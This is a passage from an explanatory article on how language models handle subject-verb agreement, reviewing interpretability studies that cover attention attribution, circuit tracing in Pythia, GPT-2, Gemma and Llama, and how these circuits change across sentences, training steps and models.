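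The terms add up exactly to the score. In an invented example, a "verb expected" feature has an activation of 2 at "cabinet". On the key side, both nouns have a "noun" feature, "keys" has a "subject noun" feature, and "cabinet" has an "object of a preposition" feature, all with an activation of 2. ("Cabinet" appears on both sides because a head can also attend to its own position.)

| Query side | Key side | Score for "keys" | Score for "cabinet" |
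|---|---|---|---|
| "verb expected" | "subject noun" | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 |
| "verb expected" | "noun" | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias | "noun" | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "verb expected" | "object of a preposition" | 0 | 2 × 2 × (−0.2) = −0.8 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 0 |

If the other three words also score 0, "keys" gets a weight of e^2.8 / (e^2.8 + 4) = 0.80. Removing the "subject noun" feature lowers the score of "keys" to 0.8 and its weight to 0.36. Removing the "object of a preposition" feature as well gives the two nouns equal weights of 0.30. The two "noun" rows raise both nouns' scores equally, so they help explain why the head attends to nouns but not why it attends more to "keys".

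The head uses the same query for every position, so the preference must come from a difference between the keys:

score for "keys" − score for "cabinet" = query · (key at "keys" − key at "cabinet")

The query determines which differences between keys affect the attention scores. A "verb expected" feature in the query can make the head attend to a token marked as the subject, but the feature that marks the subject has to be present at the noun's position.

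Something in an earlier layer has to produce the "subject noun" feature, so part of the explanation lies there. When the model processes "keys", it has only seen "The keys", so any "subject noun" feature at that position is a guess. By "cabinet", it has also seen "to", which is good evidence that "cabinet" is not the subject. A real head might therefore depend more on ruling out "cabinet" than on recognizing "keys".

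### What query-key attribution found

In the Aunt Sally example, the method found two stages. Heads at the first "Sally" attend to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key, and these heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

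Kamath and colleagues tested the later stage in the model itself. They chose the heads that contributed most to the edge, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature only from those heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They probably needed so many heads because others compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

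Several pairs of features can act independently in the same head. For "Aunt Mary Sue", one pair matched "Mary" with the word after "Mary", and another matched the names of aunts and uncles with each other. The two pairs interacted little. If agreement works like this, a head might select "keys" through several weak cues, with no single feature that means "subject".

In another case, the choice of head mattered more than the features it copied. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both prompts had strong inputs from "banana", with no clear reason for the different answers. These inputs came through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

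### How attention enters the graph, and the cost

To use these results, an analyst has to know which heads carried each edge. Standard graphs don't include this information, and it is hard to work out afterwards because an edge can span many layers. With eight heads per layer, a signal can go through any one of them or skip the layer, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 routes across three layers and about 280 billion across twelve. The number is higher still if we count the different words a signal can stop at along the way.

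Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. The part of an edge that goes through attention is then a simple sum over the heads in one layer. Each head's share, which they call its loading, is

head loading = a_s a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) × attention weight

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and W_O W_V is the head's output-value matrix. An analyst can select the edge from "keys" to "cabinet", see which heads have the largest loadings, and open the list of feature pairs for each one.

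Without transcoders, the graph lacks exact linear edges through the MLPs, so its edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for one prompt. The researchers also tried two designs that keep transcoders, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

The lists are also long, since a single score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms if each position has 100 active features, a bias and an error. The method explains each score separately, although the weight on "keys" depends on the scores of all the other words. In the invented example, an analyst who looked only at "keys" would miss the −0.8 that keeps the head from attending to "cabinet", even though the method can show it. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the word's position, so part of a score may reflect position rather than features.

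### A failed search for a subject feature

None of the case studies by Kamath and colleagues concerns agreement, but Solinsky and Pakhomov looked in Pythia-70M for a feature that marks the subject. They expected the query at the last word and the key at the subject to share this feature, which would raise their dot product and let the head pass the noun's number to the last word.

The researchers examined the final-layer head that carries much of the plural signal on the one-hop route. They had trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the head's queries and keys together. When they removed these features from the query one at a time, 113 of the removals (11.04%) weakened the connection by more than half. With 1,024 random directions, 119 removals (11.62%) did. The difference is well within chance, so they stopped using the dictionary.

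The problem may be the dictionary. It reconstructed the queries and especially the keys unusually well, but Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that these vectors contain too little information to suit a large dictionary. A query in this model has only 64 numbers, and the dictionary had 16 features for each number. The dictionary also learned to reconstruct the vectors, not to predict attention, and a small part of a query can strongly affect where a head attends.

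Contrary to the hypothesis, the Pythia head may also tend to attend to subjects whatever the query contains. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads tended to attend to correct answers in multiple-choice questions in this way, because of the bias term. If the Pythia head does the same with subjects, the subject mark would be in the key, and removing features from the query would not reveal it.

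But the test is the weakest part. The hypothesis predicts only one or a few subject features, and one feature in 1,024 adds just 0.1 percentage points to the count. The test could hardly have detected that, and a real subject feature could be among the 113. It is also odd that removing a random direction halved the effect one time in nine, because a random direction usually makes up little of a 64-dimensional vector. Either the removals were large or the connection is easy to disrupt, and both would make a useful feature harder to spot. The result is good evidence that this dictionary as a whole was no better than random directions, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the model marks subjects.

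A better test would rank the features by their effect on the attention weight itself, check whether the top ones respond to subjects, and include the keys.

### Finding the smallest cause of an attention weight

Another approach needs no dictionary. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which a head would not have attended to a word. They get the candidate directions from the head's own weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the query-key matrix into pairs of directions, so that

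score = sum over k of (x · u_k) σ_k (v_k · y)

where u_k is a direction in the query position's residual stream, v_k is the matching direction at the other position, and σ_k is the strength of the match. Usually a few pairs account for most of the preference.

Relative attention accounts for competition between words by subtracting the average score of the other words from a word's score. In the invented example, "keys" has a relative attention of 2.8 − 0 = 2.8. The "subject noun" feature contributes 2.0 of this. The "noun" features contribute only 0.6, because "cabinet" has them too. The "object of a preposition" feature contributes the other 0.2 by lowering the score of "cabinet". A list of contributions for "keys" alone would omit this effect.

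Relative attention is still a linear substitute for softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the real attention weight instead. Its method, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as one possible signal. It ranks the signals with integrated gradients, then removes them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the invented example, if a single signal carried the subject mark, removing it would lower the weight on "keys" from 0.80 to 0.36. With a threshold of 0.4, the search would stop there. ACC++ then repeats the process on the earlier heads that produced the signal.

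The new version gave much smaller circuits. In Gemma-2 2B, on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal, and tested whether the description fit the signal's strongest examples better than it fit random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. They acknowledge that this is a weak test.

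The ACC++ paper tests the method on names, years and gendered pronouns, but not on number agreement. For agreement, ACC++ would complement an attribution graph rather than replace it, because it traces what makes a head attend to "keys". The plural signal that the head copies from "keys" would appear in the trace only if it also affected attention.

### Replacing or simplifying the attention layers

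A transcoder replaces an MLP with features, and attention can be replaced in a similar way. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained layers with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, so it can be labeled like a feature.

According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined these layers with transcoders, and a public tool now lets users make graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. The team released the dictionaries in April 2026. The small heads appear as nodes, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. In a graph for the running example, the plural signal could pass through a labeled node between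 "keys" and "cabinet", with a list of the features that contribute to the attention to "keys". That list would still describe the replacement layer, which may select the noun differently from the original heads.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, giving GPT-2 extra training to make its attention sparse. Graphs of the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads replaced more than forty. Each edge is much easier to explain, but the explanation applies to the sparse model, and the original GPT-2 may have identified subjects in another way.

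### Evidence from heads that attend to subjects

Most of the evidence about agreement shows where heads attend, not why. Africa labeled some GPT-2 heads "Primary Subject-Anchor" because they attend strongly from the verb to the subject, but described the analysis as inconclusive. The sentences analyzed, such as "Alice walks", have no attractor that could compete with the subject. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) first swaps the outputs of heads to find those that matter for agreement, then examines their attention. This is stronger evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't show why they attend where they do. Yao and colleagues don't answer that question for the main head in Pythia-1B either.

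Attention heads may move number part of the way without identifying the subject. On the two-hop route in Pythia-70M, number first moves from "keys" to "to", which a head that always attends to the previous word could do. The second hop is harder, because a head at "cabinet" has to select "to" from all the earlier words.

A researcher could test for a subject mark directly by swapping the two nouns' key vectors in a single head, before any rotation for position, and leaving the value vectors unchanged. If the key vectors carry the mark, the head should now attend to "cabinet", copy its singular number, and push the model toward "is". Repeating the test with "Near the keys, the cabinet" would show whether the head responds to the subject or just to the first noun.

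## Whether a trace holds for other sentences

A trace of "The keys to the cabinet" might describe how a model handles agreement in general, or only what it did with those five words. There are three ways in which a trace could hold for another sentence:

- The same components matter. A head that carries number in "The keys to the cabinet" also affects the verb after "The guards that liked the doctor".
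- The components play the same roles. A neuron that promotes plural verbs in one sentence also promotes them in the other.
- Values from one sentence work in another. Copying the head's output from "The guards that liked the doctor" into "The key to the cabinet" pushes the model toward "are".

A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a head could matter in two sentences but promote plural verbs in one and singular verbs in the other. A head could also play the same role in both sentences but at different strengths, and then the values would transfer poorly.

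### The Pythia-1B circuit in other sentences

Yao and colleagues found their circuit of 18 neurons and one head using sentences with a prepositional phrase. They then tested the same circuit on other kinds of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Normal gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
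| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The averages and swapped values for each sentence type came from sentences of that type. The scores therefore show that the same components matter, but not that their values are interchangeable between types.

The relative clauses were fairly easy. Their second noun was always singular, so no sentence had a plural attractor after a singular subject, and their verbs were in the past tense, which doesn't show number. The 80 Wikipedia examples were more varied. Their subjects were words such as "walls", "reasons" and "budget" instead of people, and some had long phrases before the verb. But they all began with "The" followed directly by the subject.

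Other tests moved the subject by adding an adjective or an opening phrase, such as "At the office", before it, and sufficiency was between 81% and 85%. Lengthening the phrase after the subject did not hurt sufficiency either. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns, such as "nurse" and "lawyer", and 85% with 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run", although the model itself favored the right form less strongly for these verbs (about 9 to 1 instead of 32 to 1).

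### The adverb that breaks the circuit

The circuit did much worse when an adverb came last, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%. After the swap, the model still favored the original verb by about 1.75 to 1, whereas in the other sentences the swap reversed which verb it favored. The adverb did not impair the model itself, whose normal gap rose slightly, to 3.70. Something outside the circuit must therefore contribute more to the choice of verb in these sentences.

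Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons may work only when the model predicts a verb directly after a noun phrase. That can't be the whole explanation, because sufficiency was 80% for the object relative clauses, which end in a verb ("liked"). The problem may be specific to adverbs, or to words that make a verb very likely to come next.

The swap replaced the head's output and the neurons' values together, so it doesn't show which of the two stopped mattering. Swapping only the head's output at "often" would show whether number still arrives by that route. If it does, the next step would be to keep the earlier parts of the circuit and look for other neurons that turn number into a verb form, as Yao and colleagues propose.

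### Values taken from another kind of sentence

Yao and colleagues also copied the circuit's values between sentence types. For each sentence, they picked a random donor whose subject had the opposite number. The table gives the sufficiency for three kinds of donor:

| Sentence receiving the values | From prepositional phrase | From subject relative clause | From simple sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
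| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 59% |
| Subject relative clause | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Object relative clause | 72% | 82% | 53% |
| Simple | 85% | 93% | 78% |

Values from relative clauses worked even better in the prepositional sentences than values from other prepositional sentences. This is good evidence that the circuit represents number in much the same way in both kinds of sentence, even with different nouns. It is less clear that each part of the circuit does so separately, because the swap sets the last neurons directly and could change the verb even if the head's output didn't transfer well.

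Simple sentences were poor donors. In "The guard", the model predicts the verb at the subject, so no head has to move number from an earlier word. The head's output may therefore contain less of the number signal. That would also explain why the circuit is least necessary in simple sentences, though its components still matter there.

### Adjacent and separated subjects

Finlayson and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in 2021, that GPT-2 has one mechanism for subjects next to the verb and another for subjects further away. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each. They patched each neuron with its value from the same prompt with the opposite subject number, and measured

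indirect effect = (ratio after the change / normal ratio) − 1

where the ratio is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. If a neuron raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.2, its effect is 1. They averaged the effects over the prompts and compared the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer.

When the subject was directly before the verb, the effects grew steadily toward the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. This second pattern appeared in all five sizes of GPT-2 and in Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model. XLNet showed the second pattern for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is because XLNet is trained to predict words in many different orders.

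Part of this may have a simpler explanation. If the changes are made at the subject, a change in the last layer can affect the verb only when the model also predicts the verb from that position. When another word comes between the subject and the verb, no attention layer remains to carry the change forward, so the effect must be zero. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder, so its subject is never at the prediction position, even in a simple sentence. The two patterns would then partly reflect where the number information has to go, rather than two learned ways of handling agreement.

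Later work confirms a difference between subjects next to the verb and subjects separated from it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M uses one of its plural-verb features, 4:attn:429, to choose a verb only when words come between the subject and the verb, which fits the three routes they describe. But in Pythia-1B the same circuit affects both kinds of sentence, so the evidence doesn't support two completely separate mechanisms.

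Finlayson and colleagues also checked whether the same neurons were important in different structures. In GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures tended to share more of these neurons, but the researchers showed the layer that best matched their expectations, which weakens this evidence. In Transformer-XL, the important neurons depended more on the attractor's number than on the kind of phrase it was in. A circuit tested only with singular attractors, like the Pythia-1B circuit in relative clauses, might therefore omit something that matters with plural ones.

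### What a single noun or verb can hide

Suppose a researcher traces agreement in Pythia-70M using only "The child" and "The children". The embedding feature for plural people and organizations, we:108, would look like a general plural feature, and the researcher could wrongly conclude from the trace that it also marks "keys" as plural.

A researcher can also underestimate where a feature matters by looking only at the words that activate it most strongly. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed we:1173, the embedding feature for plural objects, from plural subjects in their relative-clause sentences, the model moved 53% of the way toward singular verbs, even though those sentences are mostly about people. Removing the other feature moved it equally far.

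A single verb pair can be similarly misleading, because a feature can favor "is" over "are" for reasons other than number. This is less of a concern for the Pythia-1B circuit because of the 36 extra verb pairs.

Some features recur across sentence types. In Gemma-2 2B, one plural feature in the embeddings had the strongest effect in all three types that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested. A second had a clear effect in both kinds of relative-clause sentence but did not pass their threshold in sentences with a prepositional phrase. An embedding depends only on the word, so these features are equally active on a given noun in any sentence, but the rest of the model uses them more in some sentences than in others.

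### Agreement with invented nouns

In September 2026, Studdiford and Misra tested models on invented nouns, using 2,800 pairs of sentences. The models had learned these nouns only from captioned pictures of an imaginary creature, so they could not do well just by having learned which verbs usually follow each noun, as they could with familiar nouns.

Across 50 training runs, the smaller of their two models chose the right verb 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 67.4% with pictures of a different creature and 69.5% with plain pink blobs. During training, the new singular embedding moved toward those of real singular nouns, and the new plural embedding moved toward those of real plural nouns. This is behavioral evidence that the models' agreement doesn't depend entirely on experience with particular words.

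Studdiford and Misra also tested whether interventions developed on real nouns would work on the invented ones. All four methods they tried still shifted the model's choice of verb. Two of the methods add a fixed vector, which could change the verb whatever the subject was. The other two are more informative because they swap values between sentences with the singular and plural nouns, which can succeed only if the invented nouns produce different values where the model uses number. None of the four methods traces a complete path from the noun to the verb, and all the test sentences followed the same basic pattern, with up to three prepositional phrases.

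### When the role recurs but the feature doesn't

Two attribution graphs can describe the same process with different features. For example, the model had to promote the same word in each of the twelve "during" prompts from Ameisen and colleagues, but no single feature was active on all of them.

Narrow features make this likely. Suppose a feature that promotes "during" is active in 80% of the contexts where the model predicts that word. If the twelve prompts were independent, the chance that the feature is active on all of them would be 0.8^12, or about 7%. Other features could fill the same role on the remaining prompts. Counting the features that two agreement graphs share could therefore make the mechanisms look less similar than they are.

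This problem, called feature splitting, has two forms. In one, a dictionary learns near-duplicate features. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two plural-verb features in Pythia-70M's last attention layer that were always active together. Such pairs clutter a graph, but they should recur together in other sentences. In the other, the dictionary splits a general property into narrower features, such as one for plural people and one for plural objects. "The guards" and "The keys" can then activate different plural features even if the model processes them the same way.

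Comparing supernodes instead of individual features helps, but it relies on the analyst's labels. Two groups labeled "plural noun" that share no features could have the same function or belong to different mechanisms. Swapping the groups' contributions between the sentences would be a better test than comparing their labels.

### Averaging over many sentences

To go beyond one prompt, researchers usually score each component on many sentences and average the scores. This finds components that matter often, but it can also combine mechanisms that never work together. Suppose half the sentences depend on one head and half on another, and each head scores 2 where it matters and 0 elsewhere. Both would average 1, and the resulting circuit would contain two heads of medium importance, even though each sentence depends strongly on one head and not at all on the other.

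Many automated searches also add up scores across word positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a component seem unimportant if it helps at one position and hurts at another. For example, a connection with scores of 0.8 at "keys" and −0.7 at "cabinet" would total only 0.1. The paper also shows that a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

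Both problems were noticeable in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with a name. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of sentences changed only 3.9%. Haklay and colleagues therefore score each connection separately at each position, including the connections through which attention moves information between words. On a task about years, this produced circuits with far fewer connections and similar faithfulness.

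Sentences of different lengths need another step, because the fifth word doesn't play the same role in all of them. Haklay and colleagues use a schema to divide each sentence into labeled spans, then add up the scores within each span. A schema for agreement might have spans for the subject, the preposition and the phrase after it, so "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the old oak cabinet" would line up. Language models can write and apply such schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas written by people.

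The spans have to appear in the same order in every sentence, so "Near the keys, the cabinet" would need a separate schema. Scores can still cancel within a span. For agreement, if one span is labeled "subject", the schema already specifies which noun is the subject, so a consistent circuit doesn't show that the model finds the subject in the same way every time.

### Testing features with probe prompts

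Another approach starts from a graph for one sentence and tests its features on other prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does this by choosing concepts from the original prompt, writing short new prompts about them, and recording where each feature is most active. It then groups features with similar patterns.

Testing a feature from an agreement graph on other sentences could help decide whether it represents "plural noun" or "plural subject". If it is active on "keys" in both "The keys" and "I lost the keys", "plural noun" fits better. If it is active only in "The keys", it may have more to do with subjects. Varying the noun would show whether the feature responds to plurals in general or only to plural nouns for physical objects.

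In the paper's prompts about capital cities, about 64% of the features carried over when only the places changed. Early-layer features carried over much more often than late ones. This makes sense if the late features promote particular answers, which change with the place. In number agreement, many different subjects take the same answer, "are", so late features might carry over better.

The results depend on which probes the researcher chooses. For example, the probes didn't give useful groups for a French prompt until the researcher added French probes to the English ones. The tests also kept the sentence structure the same, so they don't show whether the features would still be active in a sentence with a relative clause or an extra adverb. Even when probe prompts show that a feature recurs, showing that it still affects the verb takes an intervention.

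### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues also look for connections that hold for every prompt. At a single position, the basic connection from one feature to another is

prompt-independent weight = decoder vector of the source · encoder vector of the target

Both vectors stay the same after training. In the invented graph for "The keys to the cabinet", the weight from the singular-noun feature S to the plural-verb feature V is −0.25. Whenever S is active, it pushes V down in proportion to S's activation, apart from the effect of rescaling.

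However, almost every pair of features has some weight between them. A dictionary can have millions of features in a space with only thousands of dimensions, so many unrelated vectors overlap. A feature for chemical formulas might have a weight of 0.4 to V by accident. If the two are never active together, this connection never affects the model, but it would look stronger than the real one from S. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

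To reduce it, they use how often features are active together:

corrected weight = weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation)

The averages cover many tokens of ordinary text. For the chemical feature, the product of the activations is always zero, so the corrected weight is zero. Suppose V's activation is 2 whenever it is active, and a useful source feature with a weight of 0.3 has an activation of 4 on half of those tokens and 0 on the rest. The ratio of averages is then 2, and the corrected weight is 0.6.

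This correction works badly when one feature turns another off. If S suppresses V completely, they are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero even though the connection matters. That could be a serious problem for agreement, since a plural subject in Pythia-70M mainly suppresses a preference for singular verbs.

These weights also leave out attention, which has to carry number from "keys" to "cabinet". A researcher can include a head by passing the source feature's decoder vector through the head's output-value matrices before comparing it with the target feature's encoder vector. This gives a fixed weight for what the head would copy from "keys", but whether the head attends to "keys" depends on the sentence.

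## Whether a trace holds for other models, training stages and languages

A trace of agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1B might not describe the same model earlier in training, a different model, or similar sentences in another language. In each case, the algorithm or the components could differ. The algorithm is the sequence of steps, such as marking "keys" as plural, copying that information to "cabinet" and favoring "are". The components are the neurons, heads and features that carry out the steps, and they can change while the algorithm stays the same.

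Comparing components by name between two separately trained models makes little sense. The heads in a layer start out random and interchangeable, so head 7 in one model has no special relation to head 7 in another. Researchers can still compare what the heads do and how deep in the network they are.

### How the Pythia-1B circuit changed during training

Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1B and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M through all 143,000 training steps. The ten runs' median accuracy on agreement fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end, while the agreement gap barely changed. In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period while the gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48, so the later circuit was not better in every way.

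The circuit changed much more than the behavior did. To measure its size at the subject, they ranked the neurons by relevance patching and estimated how many of the top ones it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each head at the prediction position by the lower of the two measures. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Training step | Subject neurons | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
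|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Of the 21 subject neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still among the final 31. The main head, in contrast, changed from head 7 in layer 15 to head 7 in layer 13. The routing test showed that most of the important neurons' effect passed through the layer 15 head early in training and through the layer 13 head by the end.

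The model still marked the subject's number, carried it forward and chose a verb form, but the last step must have changed. The early heads were in layer 15, the final layer, where no MLP can read a head's output, so they had to favor a verb form directly. Once the main head was in layer 13, neurons in the last two layers could do part of that work, and the final circuit includes eight of them.

The route also changed during training. At step 2,000, the head in layer 13 got almost no number information from the preposition. By the end of training, its link from the preposition was about half as strong as its link from the subject. The two main heads in layer 15 hardly used the preposition at any stage. A trace from early in training would therefore not have shown the route through "to".

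Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuit reorganizes. They hypothesize that the first circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialized one.

### Ten runs of the same model

The ten runs of Pythia-410M have the same design but different random seeds. The table shows how each changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The model has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

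| Seed | Subject neurons, early → final | Leading head, early → final |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 → 12 | Layer 22, head 11 (no change) |
| 1 | 462 → 6 | Layer 19, head 15 (no change) |
| 2 | 345 → 48 | Layer 23, head 10 → layer 21, head 9 |
| 3 | 491 → 30 | Layer 23, head 11 → layer 23, head 0 |
| 4 | 446 → 255 | Layer 17, head 8 → layer 22, head 6 |
| 5 | 477 → 29 | Layer 20, head 15 (no change) |
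| 6 | 569 → 8 | Layer 21, head 6 → layer 22, head 4 |
| 7 | 473 → 14 | Layer 17, head 3 (no change) |
| 8 | 467 → 14 | Layer 22, head 7 → layer 16, head 13 |
| 9 | 472 → 58 | Layer 23, head 1 → layer 16, head 14 |

Every run ended with fewer subject neurons than it had at step 2,000, and in every run a few late heads carried most of the number information. On average, the final leading head was 83% of the way through the network, close to the 81% in Pythia-1B.

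Other Pythia-1B results were less consistent. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, but it moved to an earlier layer in only three. The leading head's final score ranged from 32% to 88%, so a circuit with a single head would describe some runs much better than others.

Seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes, which are sudden increases in a model's training error. Their counts of important neurons jumped at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 remained good at agreement, but none of its 12 important neurons from step 50,000 were among the final 30. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and relearned agreement in the last 20,000 steps. It ended with 255 important neurons, only one of which had been among its 35 at step 50,000.

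In the other eight runs, most of the important neurons stayed important. The two disrupted runs show that a network can replace nearly all of its top-ranked subject neurons and still end up with the same behavior.

### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reported a similar pattern, in which the components change but the algorithm stays stable. They traced circuits of heads and MLPs in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for four tasks, including subject-verb agreement after phrases like "The keys on the cabinet".

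But they tested the stability of the algorithm on only one task, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They first worked out the steps in the finished Pythia-160M. Then, for each step, they calculated

share = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could feed the next step

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that choose the name. But individual heads changed function over the same period. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion.

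For agreement, Tigges and colleagues measured only the models' behavior, the size of the circuits and how much their membership changed. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72) with steadier membership. These measurements don't show that the agreement algorithm is stable. To test that, a researcher could calculate similar shares for the subject neurons, the heads and the final neurons at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, the share for the step from the main head to later neurons would probably be close to zero early in training, because the circuit's heads were then in the last layer.

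### Before step 2,000

Michaelov and Arnett studied the earliest stages of training, when models go from always preferring "is" to following the nearest noun. They found the reverse pattern for other verbs. At first, the models preferred plural forms like "admire" to "admires", whatever the subject. Then accuracy fell for plural subjects followed by a singular attractor and rose for singular subjects.

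The model initially favors whichever verb form is more common in the training text. "Is" is more common than "are", but "admire" is more common than "admires", so the singular is not the initial default for every verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a singular default for verbs in the finished Pythia-70M, so for most verbs that default probably develops later in training.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs of words go together, and then longer patterns. The results for verbs whose singular form takes two tokens fit this account. The models went through the same stages later for these verbs, perhaps because they have to look back past the verb's first token to find the noun.

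The study measured only the models' output, so it's unclear what happens to the nearest-noun rule inside the network. Training might remove the rule, or a new route might outweigh it. If the rule survives, it could cause some of the attraction errors in finished models. Tracing the effect of changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" at successive checkpoints would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Plural marking in larger models

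Solinsky and Pakhomov also looked for number features in the embeddings of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In each model, one plural feature mattered most in all three sentence types they tested. The table shows how far each model shifted toward singular verbs when they removed this feature from a plural subject, and toward plural verbs when they added it to a singular subject.

| Sentence type | Gemma, removed | Gemma, added | Llama, removed | Llama, added |
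|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a relative clause | 56% | 26% | 46% | 69% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 47% | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Within a relative clause | 110% | 37% | 88% | 96% |

(A score of 110% means that the change went past the model's normal preference for the singular sentence.)

Gemma resembles Pythia-70M, in which removing a plural feature has a much larger effect than adding one. In Llama, by contrast, adding the main plural feature works better than removing it in all three types of sentence, while for the weaker plural features the two effects are similar.

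One possible reason is that Llama needs fewer plural features to work together. Llama has only two important ones, while Pythia has seven or eight for each type of sentence, so adding just one to Pythia may not be enough. But Gemma has only one to three and still shows the asymmetry, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The Llama result is consistent with a singular default, because if a model marks only the plural, adding that mark to a singular noun should work well. Like Pythia, the larger models have few singular features. Gemma had none that passed the threshold. Llama had one, and it mattered only for agreement within a relative clause, with a strength of 32% in each direction.

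This replicates only the part of the circuit that marks nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not check whether Gemma and Llama send number to the verb by the same three routes as Pythia-70M.

### Which models researchers have traced

Most detailed work on agreement uses small open models. These are the main left-to-right models in which researchers have traced at least part of the mechanism in English:

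| Model | Parameters | What they traced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | Features and routes from subject to verb |
| GPT-2 | Up to 1.5 billion | Effects of neurons in each layer, and circuits of heads |
| Pythia-410M, ten runs | 410 million | Subject neurons and heads during training |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | A head and 18 neurons |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | A head, its number direction and later neurons |
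| Gemma-2 2B | 2 billion | Feature circuits and an attribution graph |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | Neuron circuits and embedding features |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | Neuron circuits |

The main attribution-graph studies of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced behaviors other than grammatical number, such as addition. Evidence about number agreement from models of at most 9 billion parameters may not apply to much larger ones, although agreement is simple enough that even Pythia-70M usually gets it right.

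### English and Spanish in Gemma 2B

Comparing two languages in the same model is more direct, because the heads and neurons are the same. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared English sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager" with Spanish ones like "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer").

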